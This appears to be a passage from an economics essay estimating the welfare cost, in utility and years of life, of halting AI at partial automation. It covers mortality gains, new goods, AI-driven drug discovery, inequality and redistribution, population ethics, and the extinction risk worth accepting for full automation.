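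Economists more often express a welfare loss as the percentage by which consumption would have to rise every year to make people as well off as in the better future. For an immediate singularity, this percentage is infinite at any γ, because no finite increase in consumption would raise utility to its ceiling. This is true even at γ = 3, where the loss is worth only four months of life.

Delaying the singularity by twenty years reduces the percentage from infinite to 82%, although the loss in utility falls by only a little more than half. The percentage falls so much because people can now receive compensation during the twenty years before the singularity would have happened. This makes the percentage a bad choice for a headline measure, since it can differ greatly between two similar losses.

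### Putting the loss in dollars

Small gains are easier to value in money. In *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, the economist Clancy considers a single year in which American income grows by 2.1% instead of 2%. Each person gets an extra $90 a year, which adds up to $765 billion over 25 working years for 340 million people. He adds $479 billion for the medical progress that would come with it, for a total of about $1.2 trillion.

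Adding up dollars in this way is reasonable for a gain of 0.1%, which is too small to change marginal utility much, but it would overstate the value of a doubling. If every extra dollar counted as much as a dollar does today (with allowance for ordinary growth), the doubling would be worth $1 million per person. At γ = 2, it is worth half that. Adding up dollars would give a singularity infinite value, although the gain in utility is only twice the gain from the doubling.

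Coefficient Giving's *What Is Progress Worth?* (2026), a calculator that goes with Clancy's essay, avoids this problem by measuring a policy's value as the cash people would need today to be equally well off without it. The bottom row of the table measures the loss from stopping in the same way. In the model, a doubled economy that grows at 2% has an interest rate of 6%, so each person's expected consumption is worth $2 million today. To be as well off as they would be with 10% growth, each person would need three times as much consumption every year, which would cost another $4 million.

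But at $40,000 a unit, 8.3 units of utility are worth only $333,000. The cash needed to compensate one person at existing prices is twelve times as large. Both figures are correct. A factor of four arises because a dollar is worth a quarter as much to people whose consumption has doubled. The remaining factor of three arises because the compensation would make them richer still, so each further dollar would do less for them. A dollar figure for the loss therefore means very little without the living standard of the people who would receive the money. A government also could not pay this compensation to everybody, because the goods for them to buy would not exist.

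### The loss in years of life

Years of life are the most useful unit here because they can be compared directly with a risk of death. They also stay finite for any γ above 1, but they depend on the VSL. Clancy cites a Department of Health and Human Services range of $282,000 to $1.5 million for a year of life, and Jones uses $250,000. The 12.5-unit loss is worth 1.8 years of life at the bottom of the department's range and four months at the top.

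A central case has γ = 1.5, a doubling, and a limit that prevents 10% growth from year 20 onward. The loss is 14.8 units, which is 4.2% of lifetime utility, or two and a half years of life at Jones's valuation. If the limit prevented a singularity in year 20, the loss would be 4.3 years of life.

The size of the level gain changes this result only moderately. With 10% growth as the alternative, the loss is 3.2 years of life if partial automation raises consumption by 20%, and 1.7 years if it raises consumption fourfold. Changing γ has a far larger effect. If partial automation doubles consumption and the dates stay the same, the loss is about seven months of life at γ = 2 and 22 years at γ = 1.

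## Adding what consumption leaves out: longer lives and new goods

The central estimate of the loss, two and a half years of life per person, is based only on how much people consume. It leaves out longer lives and new goods, either of which could matter more than all the consumption gains.

### Why extra years keep their value

If γ is 2, infinite wealth adds only 1 unit of utility to a year that is already worth 6. Another year of life adds at least 6 units, and close to 7 for someone very rich, who would gain almost nothing from another dollar. Jones describes mortality gains as "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, since both change people's chances of being alive.

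In his welfare function, halving the yearly risk of death from 1% to 0.5% lowers the discount rate r from 2% to 1.5%. The value of a singularity then rises from 7/0.02 = 350 to 7/0.015 = 467. The extra 117 units are nearly five times the 25 that infinite consumption alone adds.

People benefit from lower mortality even if they aren't rich. In the last row of the next table, growth stays at 2% and only the risk of death changes.

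| Gain over a world without AI | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent 10% growth from today | 200 | 38 | 17 | 6 |
| Singularity today | Infinite | 67 | 25 | 8 |
| Half the risk of death, ordinary growth | 139 | 120 | 113 | 108 |

The value of lower mortality barely depends on γ, because Jones sets the value of a year of life at today's consumption to 6 in every case.

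Halving mortality has a much larger effect in his model than it would in reality. He gives everyone the same 1% annual risk of death at every age, so halving it raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Real death rates roughly double with every eight years of adult age, so halving them would give a 60-year-old the death rate of a 52-year-old and lengthen the average life by about eight years. For a 40-year-old with forty years left, eight more years are worth about 34 units at γ = 2, after discounting by 1% a year for impatience. That is less than a third of the figure in the table, but still more than the 23 units that infinite consumption throughout the original forty years would be worth.

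People would need medicine that slows or reverses ageing to gain a century of life. Bostrom assumes that rejuvenation could hold everyone's mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, around 0.07% a year. Average remaining life expectancy would then rise from 40 years to 1,400, a 35-fold increase. In Jones's function, the same death rate less than doubles lifetime utility, from 325 to about 620, because the function discounts future years by 1% a year for impatience. At that rate, a year of life two centuries away counts for only about an eighth of a year now.

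People may also value later years less for reasons other than impatience. Few would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them at once. Bostrom allows for this by using a CRRA function over years of life, with a curvature of 0.26 from health economics. Without discounting, 1,400 years are then worth about 14 times as much as 40.

He rejects the stronger view that a life is full at about seventy and that further years add little. As evidence, he cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

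### How much depends on who delivers the medicine

Jones assumes the lower death rate only for an AI that can produce 10% growth or a singularity. Partial automation would also improve medicine, so the welfare lost by stopping there should include only the medical gains that need full automation.

The next table adds lower mortality to the central case, in which γ is 1.5, consumption doubles in both futures, and full automation brings 10% growth from year 20. In every row except the first, full automation also halves the risk of death in year 20.

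| What happens to mortality | Welfare forgone | Years of life per person |
|---|---|---|
| No change in either future | 14.8 | 2.5 |
| Partial automation halves it at the same time | 19.1 | 3.2 |
| Partial automation halves it ten years later | 34.0 | 5.7 |
| Partial automation achieves half of the reduction | 67.4 | 11.2 |
| Partial automation achieves none of it | 103 | 17.2 |

The loss rises slightly even if partial and full automation bring the same improvements in medicine, because people live longer and so go without the extra consumption for more years. If only full automation brings those improvements, the loss is seven times the original estimate. These figures use Jones's constant risk of death. With death rates that rise with age, the effect of mortality would be perhaps a third as large, but in the bottom row it would still be larger than the effect of consumption.

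### What AI has done for medicine so far

Medicine can advance without the most general AI systems, and the best evidence is that it already has. AlphaFold predicts protein shapes and does little else. Rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's treatment for a fatal scarring disease of the lungs, is probably the furthest along in development of the drugs for which AI both found the target and designed the molecule. As Mint's *This biotech used AI to make a new pain drug* describes, Insilico's software picked out a protein that nobody had linked to the disease, then designed molecules to attack it. Chemists made and tested nearly 80 of them before choosing one. The process took 18 months, whereas drug discovery typically takes several years.

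Insilico then tested the drug on 71 patients, and side effects were about as common with the drug as with a placebo, according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*. Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that patients taking 60 mg a day could breathe out 98.4 ml more air after twelve weeks than at the start. A trial that small can't establish that the drug works, but Insilico has started larger trials that could, according to Proffitt (2026) in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*.

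Large drug companies also say AI has made the early stages much faster. In Ya Libnan's *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026), Novo Nordisk says it now needs three rounds of designing, making and testing a molecule instead of eight, and that each takes four weeks instead of eight. Together, these cut the work from 64 weeks to 12. Sanofi says AI let it skip one study of an asthma drug and save at least a year. These are the companies' own claims, and nobody can observe how long the same work would have taken without AI.

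Testing in people is the main limit on how much AI can speed up drug development. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, which draws on guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives up to two years for mid-stage trials and one to four years for late-stage trials. A drug takes 10 to 15 years to reach the market. If half of a twelve-year process comes before human trials and AI halves that part, patients get the drug three years sooner. Even infinitely fast discovery would save only six years. Insilico's co-chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, who took part in a trial of his own company's pain drug, answered "no freaking way" when asked whether, in his experience, AI would disrupt such studies.

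Better predictions could help more than faster ones. Nearly nine in ten conventional drugs fail in trials, so doubling the success rate would double the number of new treatments without more patients or time. It isn't clear whether AI has improved the success rate. An analysis that Mint cites found that nearly 80% of AI-enabled drugs passed early trials but only about 20% passed mid-stage ones. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a mid-stage success rate of 45% for companies built around AI, compared with 29% for the whole industry. The 20% and 45% figures cover different sets of drugs, and both rest on few trials.

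No regulator has yet approved an AI-designed drug. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis treatment, and the FDA should decide on it in early 2027. But according to IntuitionLabs, zasocitinib came from physics-based modeling that began around 2016 and aimed at a known target, so it is weak evidence about recent AI.

The argument that full automation would remove the bottleneck is mostly about the number of researchers. Machines that could do everything a biomedical researcher does might replace tens of thousands of top researchers with the equivalent of hundreds of millions. Some of that effort would go into trials themselves. A more capable system might predict a drug's effects so well that regulators would accept smaller trials, or none. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* reports that companies have already started to simulate trials in the hope of raising the success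 rate of human studies.

At Anthropic's stock market listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that trials will still take time but said he expects AI to speed them up substantially. Aliza Apple of the drug company Eli Lilly thinks that claims about curing all disease overstate what AI can do.

The evidence favors partial automation for curing particular diseases, because current systems already speed up discovery and more machine researchers would still have to wait for the same patients in trials. But nobody knows whether specialised tools would be enough to reverse ageing, and a trial of a drug that slows ageing could last decades unless researchers find an early sign that it works. Most of the 103 units depend on large gains in lifespan, so the uncertainty about ageing covers nearly the full range of values in the table. A ten-year lag is a reasonable middle assumption, and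 it more than doubles the original loss.

### Lives lost to delay

Bostrom's main objection to stopping is that people die in the meantime. He counts 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year. If full automation would eventually halve the death rate, delaying it by a year would deprive about 31 million people of years of life.

Slow clinical trials weaken this argument less than they seem to, because a limit that delays every medical advance by one year causes the same undiscounted loss whether the advances take five years to arrive or thirty. On Jones's figures with γ = 2, each person would lose 2.2 units of utility, or more than four months of life, if a halving of mortality came a year later. They would lose only 0.5 units if a singularity came a year later, after consumption had doubled, so most of the case against a short delay is about health.

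However, the argument applies only to medical progress that the limit delays. Bostrom doubts that systems just short of human-level generality would reduce mortality quickly, because new treatments must pass long trials and then reach patients around the world. The same trials would delay treatments from a superintelligence, unless regulators trusted its predictions enough to waive them.

Bostrom agrees that effective anti-ageing therapies from specialised or less general AI would change the result. Suppose people became confident that such therapies would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years. Waiting fifty years for full automation would then involve less risk of dying than waiting ten years does now. The therapies would not need to exist yet, because people could plan on them once they were foreseeable. But when he discounts future years at 3%, even a fall in mortality to 1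 in 1,400 a year lengthens the best pause only modestly, because his model assumes that most improvements in safety come soon after a pause begins.

A limit on general systems might also restrict the specialised tools that medicine needs. Software that can design a therapy may also help someone design a pathogen, and Bostrom lists new bioweapons among the dangers that specialised AI could bring before full automation. A government worried about extinction might regulate biological AI more tightly than office software, which would delay the medical benefits that make partial automation attractive.

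Some people with much to gain from faster medical progress still prefer to wait. Haggstrom, who was 58 when he wrote *Full speed ahead*, finds the case for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances because he thinks AI might kill him before he is 65. Bostrom would not argue that it is morally correct to consider only people now alive.

### Why new goods raise the ceiling

All the results for γ above 1 rely on a fixed utility ceiling. In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, the economist Philip Trammell imagines a society whose only good is horses. Its economists would find that each extra horse adds less utility than the last and conclude that utility has an upper limit. They would be right about horses, but the limit doesn't apply to consumption in general, because a middle-class American today seems better off than anyone could be with unlimited horses and nothing else.

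Part of the appeal of owning many horses is owning more than the neighbors. Trammell removes this part by giving everyone in the horse society the same increase, so nobody rises in rank.

Trammell and Jones turn this into a model in which total utility is the sum of the utilities from each good. The utility from each good has a limit, so a new good raises the limit on total utility. In a version that Trammell presents, people spread their spending evenly across all goods. If consumption doubles and the range of goods stays the same, people get twice as much of each good and utility moves closer to its limit. If the range doubles too, they consume the same amount of each good but have twice as many goods. Utility then doubles, and an extra dollar adds as much utility as it did before.

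A new product raises the ceiling only if no amount of existing goods could make up for not having it. A loaf of bread twice the usual size fails this test because people could already buy two loaves, but antibiotics pass it. Nathan Rothschild was the richest man in the world in the 1830s, and he died at 58 of an infection. Trammell and Jones, quoted by Pethokoukis in *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*, note that $10 worth of antibiotics could probably cure it today.

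GDP can entirely leave out the gains from new goods. Trammell and Jones imagine an economy that produces only food, with productivity growing at 5% a year. Someone then invents the string quartet, whose productivity grows at 1%. As people fill up on food, they spend a growing share of their income on music, and GDP growth falls from 5% toward 1%. Without string quartets, GDP would keep growing at 5% and eventually be far higher, but people would be worse off. A comparison of partial and full automation could go wrong in the same way if full automation mostly produced more of what people already have.

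At γ = 2, raising the utility ceiling ū from 7 to 8 adds 1 unit of utility to every year, or 1/0.02 = 50 units over a lifetime. That is twice what infinite consumption adds if the ceiling stays at 7.

### Inferring utility from the value of life

To measure how much new goods have mattered, Trammell and Jones work backward from the VSL, using the relationship

lifetime utility = VSL × marginal utility

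Nobody can observe marginal utility directly, but people's saving shows how fast it changes. If someone is content with how much they save, a dollar spent today must be worth as much to them as that dollar with interest, spent later. Marginal utility must therefore fall each year by the interest rate minus the rate of impatience. Substituting this into the growth rate of lifetime utility gives

growth in lifetime utility = growth in the VSL + impatience − interest rate

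The method doesn't require an assumption about γ or a price index that compares smartphones with horses. Anything that makes life better, including cleaner air or more freedom, should make people willing to pay more to stay alive.

In the United States, the value of a statistical life (VSL) grew by 6.0% a year between 1940 and 2024, before adjusting for inflation. With impatience at 1% and an interest rate of 4.7%, lifetime utility grew by 2.3% a year, reaching about seven times its 1940 level. If the VSL instead grew in proportion to income, the increase is about fivefold. The standard method, which applies a fixed utility function to consumption growth, gives only about a doubling.

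The implied marginal utility of a dollar, after inflation, was about the same for an American in 2024 as in 1940, although consumption had risen about fivefold if it grew at its usual 2% a year. With γ = 2 and a fixed range of goods, marginal utility should have fallen to about 1/28 of its 1940 level. In Trammell's model, it would have stayed the same because the range of goods grew as fast as consumption.

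This would also help explain why people seem more averse to risk than to unequal consumption over time. A sudden windfall has to be spent on today's goods, but someone who saves for old age can buy goods that don't exist yet. So γ could be 2 for a sudden gain and much lower for gains that come with new products. Jones's conclusion that even a singularity adds little would then hold only if the singularity brought no new products.

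### How fragile the result is

Each percentage point added to the interest rate lowers estimated annual growth in utility by one point, and the difference compounds over 84 years. Trammell and Jones add one point to the return on short-term government debt, because people accept a low return on it for its safety and convenience. Adding four points instead would divide their estimate of the ratio of lifetime utility today to its 1940 level by about twelve, and they find that lifetime utility would then have fallen by more than half.

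It isn't obvious which rate is right, because many households hold shares, which have earned far more than government debt, and others pay high interest on loans. Trammell and Jones are still working on how to allow for risk, and say some approaches make utility growth negative. Their other assumptions could push the result up. They assume people can buy annuities, which pay more than ordinary savings but end at death. Without annuities, the increase since 1940 would be 13-fold or 17-fold.

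Another problem with the sevenfold version is that lifetime utility rises almost ninefold by 1980 and then falls by about a fifth. People who think new goods have made life much better would not expect a decline over the decades that brought personal computers, the internet and smartphones. The most likely reason for the fall is the change of data source after 1980. If so, we can't learn much from the method about the period most relevant to AI, and the fivefold version avoids the problem only by assuming that the VSL follows income.

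The result looks more robust for the earlier period. Trammell's *Utility Growth and the VSL* tests it with a hypothetical safe asset that pays about 7% a year, far more than government debt did. With no impatience, utility still rises by 61% between 1940 and 1980, compared with 46% from consumption alone. The gap also remains if we drop 1940, when young men may have expected to die in a war.

Even if the figures are right, people may have become willing to pay more for safety for other reasons. They may have stopped believing in heaven, or come to overestimate dangers at work. Marginal utility may also have fallen faster than savers expected. Trammell finds each of these explanations partly plausible, along with faster utility growth and errors in the VSL, but doubts that any one of them explains the whole gap.

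Longer lives explain little of it. A 25-year-old American man could expect 42.5 more years in 1940 and 47.4 in 1980, an increase of less than 12%. But the method measures lifetime utility, so it includes those extra years. Adding the full mortality gain to a ceiling estimated this way would therefore count some medical progress twice.

The evidence makes a fixed ceiling hard to believe, but it shows only roughly how fast the ceiling rises. A fivefold increase in 84 years is 1.9% a year. If the utility of a year kept growing at that rate, it would pass the supposed ceiling of 7 in about eight years. But if the higher interest rate is correct, there has been no progress for new goods to explain.

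### New goods under partial automation

A ceiling that rises every year is worth even more than a single increase. If it rises by 0.01 units a year forever, lifetime utility increases by 0.01/0.02² = 25 units, as much as from an immediate singularity under a fixed ceiling or from 1% growth with logarithmic utility. A steadily rising ceiling effectively leaves utility unbounded, and much of its value again lies in the distant future.

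People invented antibiotics, air travel and smartphones in partly automated economies, so partial automation would bring new goods too. Full automation would bring them faster, but how much faster is uncertain. Sytsma's assumptions about research range from tools that give it a modest boost to agents that work many times faster than people.

Suppose ordinary research raises the ceiling by 0.01 units a year and partial automation raises it 1.5 times as fast. If full automation raises it at twice the ordinary rate from year 20, stopping at partial automation loses an additional 8 units of utility. At five times the ordinary rate, the additional loss is 59 units, or nearly ten years of life. Both figures depend on the 0.01, which is a guess, and the fivefold rise since 1940 would imply a rate several times higher.

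The gain may be smaller, because inventing more goods doesn't give people more time to enjoy them. Trammell and Jones add up the utility of each good, which makes sense for antibiotics and refrigerators because they take up little of a person's day. It makes less sense for films and games, which compete for the same hours. A machine economy might produce new entertainment a thousand times faster and raise the ceiling only slightly. Goods that save time, relieve pain or lengthen life would avoid this limit, but many of them are medical, and the mortality figures already include part of their value.

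The value of some new goods also depends on having a person supply them. Where people still teach, perform and care for one another, new services of this kind can make life better while growing too slowly to add much to GDP. Partial automation would free workers to provide more of them. Full automation could supply machine versions, but customers who want a person would not consider them the same good.

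Estimates of the ceiling's growth are too uncertain to include in the central case, so it is better to test a one-unit rise separately. If only full automation raises the ceiling by one unit, from year 20, the loss in the central case increases by 34 units, from two and a half years of life to eight. If partial automation brings half of that rise at the same time, the loss is a little over five years.

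## Who receives the gains and how many people there are

All the estimates so far assume that everyone consumes the average amount and that the same people exist in both futures. Full automation could concentrate income far more than partial automation would, which would lower the loss from stopping. It could also support many more lives, which would raise the loss if extra lives count toward welfare.

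### When the average misleads

Suppose everyone consumes 1 and γ is 2. Doubling everyone's consumption adds 0.5 to average annual utility. If average consumption instead rises tenfold but a tenth of the people get 90% of the total, they consume 90 each and everyone else consumes 1.11. The rich each gain nearly 1 unit of utility, which adds 0.10 to the average because they are a tenth of the population. The others gain 0.1 each, which adds 0.09. The tenfold rise therefore adds only 0.19, about as much as an evenly shared rise of 23%.

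The rich can't make up for this by getting richer, because under the utility ceiling at γ = 2, a tenth of the people can add at most 0.1 to the average.

| Gain in average annual utility | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling, shared evenly | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Tenfold rise, shared evenly | 2.30 | 1.37 | 0.90 |
| Tenfold rise, a tenth of people get 90% of the increase | 1.06 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
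| Tenfold rise, a tenth of people get 90% of all consumption | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.19 |

Although the last two rows have similar descriptions, everyone outside the richest tenth doubles their consumption in the third row and gets only 11% more in the fourth. Even with logarithmic utility, the tenfold rise in the fourth row is worth less than an evenly shared doubling.

### Wages and profits in the two futures

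In Jones and Tonetti's model, capital's share of income eventually falls to zero if some tasks always need people, because machines make their own tasks so cheap that nearly all spending goes to the tasks people still do. Under full automation, capital's share rises to 100%. In the intermediate case, where the share of tasks people do shrinks toward zero without reaching it, capital's share settles at around 36%, close to today's.

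Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, reach a similar result, but they assume that production needs physical machines as well as thinking, whether by people or AI. Under partial automation, physical capital therefore keeps a stable share of income, and only AI software's share fades away. Under full automation, workers' share vanishes and all income goes to physical capital, including computers and robots.

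These are long-run limits, and a high labor share doesn't guarantee an even split among workers. Growiec and colleagues expect wages to rise for people whose jobs consist of weak links, while people whose jobs machines can do earn no more than the machines cost. The 2026 paper *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* models a scenario in which automation raises total consumption by 18%, but low-skilled households with little wealth consume less than they would without it. They own too few assets to benefit from higher profits, and their wages remain exposed to automation.

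Full automation makes ownership matter much more. A Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Growiec and colleagues cite US Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. If income became as unequal as wealth is now, average consumption would have to rise 2.8-fold at γ = 1, 4.6-fold at γ = 1.5 and 7.6-fold at γ = 2 to keep average utility unchanged. At 10% annual growth, a 7.6-fold rise takes about twenty years. This calculation assumes that people consume their income, that incomes follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and that governments don't redistribute income.

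### What people earn when computers can do everything

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, works out what happens to wages when computers can do all useful work but computing power is still scarce. In the paper's model, machines eventually take over all the work that must expand for growth to continue, such as producing energy or food. People may keep some of the other work, which might include hospitality or live performance.

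Once machines do all the essential work, a person is worth the computing power it would take to replace them. In the simplest version, with one type of worker,

output = A × (Q + kH)

where Q is the total amount of computing power, H is the number of workers, k is the computing power needed to replace one worker, and A is what each unit of computing power produces. A worker's wage is A × k. It stays positive because using a computer for that job means not using it for another. But the wage doesn't rise as Q grows, so labor's share of income,

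kH / (Q + kH)

falls toward zero. People who keep the non-essential work don't escape this limit, because firms would automate their jobs if their wages exceeded the cost of the computing power.

The fall in labor's share could take a long time. Restrepo estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10^21. Even at the bottom of that range, eight billion brains have 80,000 times the computers' capacity. If replacing a worker takes as much computing power as a brain has, labor's share would fall to one half only after computing power had grown 80,000-fold. That would take more than forty years at the pace of 1980 to 2007, though the computing power used for leading AI models has recently grown much faster.

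Restrepo also finds that workers as a group don't end up poorer than they were before AI could do their work. They could always produce as they did before, without AI, and earn at least their old wages, so in a competitive economy they would join the AI economy only if it paid at least as well. The argument can fail if AI and people compete for another scarce resource, such as land or energy, though Restrepo expects AI to expand the supply of those. The argument also covers only total wages, so some workers can end up earning less.

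Our comparison should use wages under partial automation as the baseline, rather than today's wages. Partial automation makes the remaining human tasks scarce and raises the wages of people who do them. In Restrepo's model, this premium disappears once machines can do all of a worker's tasks. Workers could then earn more than they do today but less than they would have if automation had stopped.

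In the basic model, technology improves only through AI. Restrepo's second version lets computers do research, which raises the value of everything, including human work. Wages then grow at 1/(1 + β) times the growth rate of output, where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 3, the equivalent of the value Jones and Tonetti use, wages in an economy growing at 10% would grow at 2.5%, hardly more than the 2% assumed for partial automation.

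The next table applies this to a worker with average consumption who owns no capital, in the central case where full automation arrives in year 20.

| Worker's wages after full automation | Welfare the worker forgoes if society stops |
|---|---|
| Grow as fast as output, at 10% | 14.8 |
| Grow at 2.5% | 2.0 |
| Fall by 15% at once, then grow at 2.5% | 0 |
| Stop growing | −12.9 |

The first row gives the central estimate, a loss worth two and a half years of life. In the second row, the worker loses only four months. In the last row, stopping makes the worker better off by more than two years of life. Much of the welfare lost in the central case would therefore have gone to owners of capital, unless governments shared it out.

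### What redistribution would take

A much richer society could easily afford to share. In the opening example, transferring 9% of the richest tenth's consumption would double everyone else's. Average utility at γ = 2 would then rise by 0.55 instead of 0.19, and the rich would still consume 82 times as much as before. Giving everyone twice today's average consumption would take 20% of total consumption in an economy ten times as rich as today's, and 4% in one 45 times as rich.

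The money would have to come from capital, because labor would earn almost nothing to tax. Growiec and colleagues argue that a tax on AI services, such as a charge on the text a model produces, would stop working in the long run as well. Once software is abundant, nearly all income goes to the owners of scarce hardware. They favor two policies:

- A universal basic income funded by capital taxes, which pays everyone the same amount. To keep pace with the economy, the payment has to rise with capital income.
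- Universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share in the ownership of firms or machines. Its value rises with the capital stock automatically, but people must not be able to sell or accumulate their shares, or ownership would become concentrated again.

How much it matters to link payments to capital income depends on γ. At γ = 2, a payment fixed forever at ten times today's consumption gives people 90% of the possible welfare gain. With logarithmic utility, the loss from a fixed payment would keep growing as capital income grew.

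Capital can also move abroad to avoid taxes, so either policy would work better if countries acted together. Growiec and colleagues discuss a proposal to base firms' contributions on their sales within a country, which are harder to move. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and distributing the income from it.

Politics could be a bigger obstacle to sharing the gains than cost. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working today, but that under full automation nobody would miss their work. Workers who can't disrupt production have less influence over how a society shares its income. Growiec and colleagues expect capital owners to lobby for transfer payments that grow more slowly than profits. Their predictions also assume that people still control the machines and the income from them. Spreading ownership while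 most people's work is still needed therefore looks safer than relying on later taxes.

### Poor countries

Doubling the consumption of an average person in the least developed countries would cost $800 a year, or 2% of what an average American consumes. With logarithmic utility, this would raise that person's utility as much as an extra $40,000 a year would raise the American's. A level gain that reached the poorest countries would therefore do a great deal of good for its cost.

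A higher γ seems to strengthen the case, but Adhami, Bils and colleagues (2025) found in *Population and Welfare* that with γ = 2, a year of life had negative value in 84 of 101 countries in 1960. They therefore let γ rise with consumption, from about 0.2 at a fiftieth of the American level of 2006 to 2 at that level. A dollar is then worth about 20 times as much to a person in the poorest countries as to an American, compared with 2,500 times if γ is 2 everywhere. There is no evidence that the formula holds above American incomes, but if it did, doubling American consumption would capture more than three quarters of the possible gain.

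It is less clear that the gain would reach poor countries. The level gain of 2 comes mostly from automating cognitive work in a rich economy. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) reviews research finding that countries at different income levels differ sharply in how exposed their jobs are to AI and how ready they are to use it. Foreign firms would also own much of the technology. In Growiec and colleagues' model, the income from foreign-owned machines leaves the country, so residents benefit from it no more than if the machines owned themselves.

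This problem is worse under full automation. With partial automation, people in poor countries can still sell their labor at home and abroad. With full automation, a country whose people own little capital would depend on transfers from other countries, and a national tax couldn't provide them. A worldwide basic income might, but no country has a permanent basic income even for its own citizens.

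Poor countries can also grow a great deal by adopting existing technology. Consumption per person in China grew by 3.8% a year between 1960 and 2019, roughly a ninefold increase. Poor countries could still grow this way if the world stopped at partial automation. For the poorest people, whether existing technology reaches them could matter more than how far automation goes in rich countries.

### How much more people would add

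Consumption has diminishing marginal utility, but each additional person with an equally good life gets as much from it as the people before them. At γ = 2, infinite consumption adds 1 unit to a year of life worth 6. On a view that adds up everyone's utility, a population 17% larger at today's living standards would therefore be as valuable as today's population with infinite consumption.

Adhami and colleagues use this idea to measure past progress. If N people each consume c, total welfare in a year is N × u(c). They then ask how fast consumption would have to grow, with a constant population, to raise welfare as much as the actual growth in consumption and population did. The answer is

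welfare growth = v × population growth + consumption growth

where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Spreading the VSL over forty remaining years, as Jones does, gives them a v of 4.87 for the United States in 2006. An extra 1% of people therefore counts for as much as nearly 5% more consumption.

In the 101 countries studied, consumption per person grew by an average of 2.1% a year between 1960 and 2019, while welfare measured this way grew by 6.2%. Population growth accounts for two thirds of that welfare growth. Consumption per person rose sixfold in Japan and threefold in Mexico, but Mexico's population tripled while Japan's grew by 30%. Welfare therefore grew faster in Mexico, by 8.6% a year compared with 4.9% in Japan. Worldwide, consumption per person has risen 20-fold since 1500, and welfare about 3,700-fold.

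Extra people become even more valuable relative to consumption as a society gets richer. With γ = 2, the value of a year of life, v, rises from 6 today to 13 once consumption has doubled.

Faster growth may not produce more people. In the 2010s, consumption per person in Japan rose by 0.4% a year while the population shrank. Sub-Saharan Africa's population grew by more than 2.5% a year at much lower incomes. Full automation would make it easier to feed and house more people, and perhaps to settle other planets, but people would still have to want more children. Partial automation might also support a larger population than today's.

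The method assumes that a year of life added by a new birth is worth as much as a year added to an existing life. Adhami and colleagues measure the value of people who actually lived, and don't claim that societies should have more children. Applying their formula to a population many times larger goes well beyond what they defend.

### Total, average and person-affecting views

A total view adds up the utility of everyone who ever lives. An average view counts only utility per person. A person-affecting view, in the form Bostrom uses, counts only people alive now.

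To compare the three views, suppose births exactly replace deaths. On the person-affecting view, the discount rate is the usual 2% a year. On the other two views, it is the 1% for impatience, because the people who replace those who die also count. The table uses the central case, in which additional people arrive in year 20 and live as well as everyone else.

| Who counts | Welfare forgone | In years of life |
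|---|---|---|
| Only people now alive | 14.8 | 2.5 |
| The average person in each future year | 31.6 | 5.3 |
| Everyone, with equal populations in both futures | 31.6 | 5.3 |
| Everyone, with 10% more people under full automation | 95.5 | 15.9 |
| Everyone, with twice as many people under full automation | 671 | 112 |

All figures are per person alive today. A 10% increase in population triples the loss on the total view but doesn't change it on the average view. Raising γ from 1.5 to 2 reduces the consumption part of the loss from 31.6 to 6.6, but the part due to the additional people only falls from 64 to 57.

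Each view has implications that many people reject. On the total view, an enormous population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Adhami and colleagues note that 29 philosophers and economists have jointly argued that this implication isn't sufficient reason to reject the view. The average view implies that removing people with good but below-average lives would be an improvement. It can also imply that adding a few tormented people is better than adding many people with mildly good lives, if the larger group would lower the average more.

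The person-affecting view leaves out everyone born later, who would live through most of either future. Bostrom treats it as one part of a more plausible combined view, like a faction in a "moral parliament". Within the person-affecting view, giving extra weight to the worse off leads Bostrom to favor launching superintelligence even earlier, but only if the benefits reach them.

The total view gives the most extreme results when it includes the settlement of space. Bostrom argues that every year of delay loses a huge amount of welfare, because other planets and stars could be supporting vast numbers of good lives in that time. But he concludes that people who want to maximize total welfare should put safety ahead of speed. If space settlement would last a billion years, a hundred-year delay loses only a ten-millionth of its value, while extinction loses all of it.

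Under this argument, the loss depends on whether stopping at partial automation prevents people from settling space or only delays them. If settling space requires full automation, stopping forever would lose almost all the value counted by the total view, but if partial automation can get people there eventually, stopping would lose very little. The argument also depends on future lives counting almost as much as present ones. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a life a thousand years from now counts for less than one twenty-thousandth of a life today, so most of the value of settling space disappears.

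Bostrom left this longer view out of the 2026 paper and warns that including it could change which timing is best. A total view that includes space settlement puts far more welfare at stake, but it favors waiting if waiting makes eventual success more likely.

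## Converting the loss into an acceptable risk

Suppose full automation either goes well or kills everyone at once. Death has a utility of zero, so a 5% chance of extinction takes 5% off the value of the full-automation future. The gamble is worth taking as long as what remains exceeds the value of stopping, which gives

risk cutoff = welfare forgone / (welfare forgone + value of partial automation)

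At γ = 2, an immediate singularity is worth 350 units and stopping at a doubling is worth 337.5, a loss of 12.5. The cutoff is therefore 12.5/350, or 3.6%.

### Cutoffs with a safe alternative

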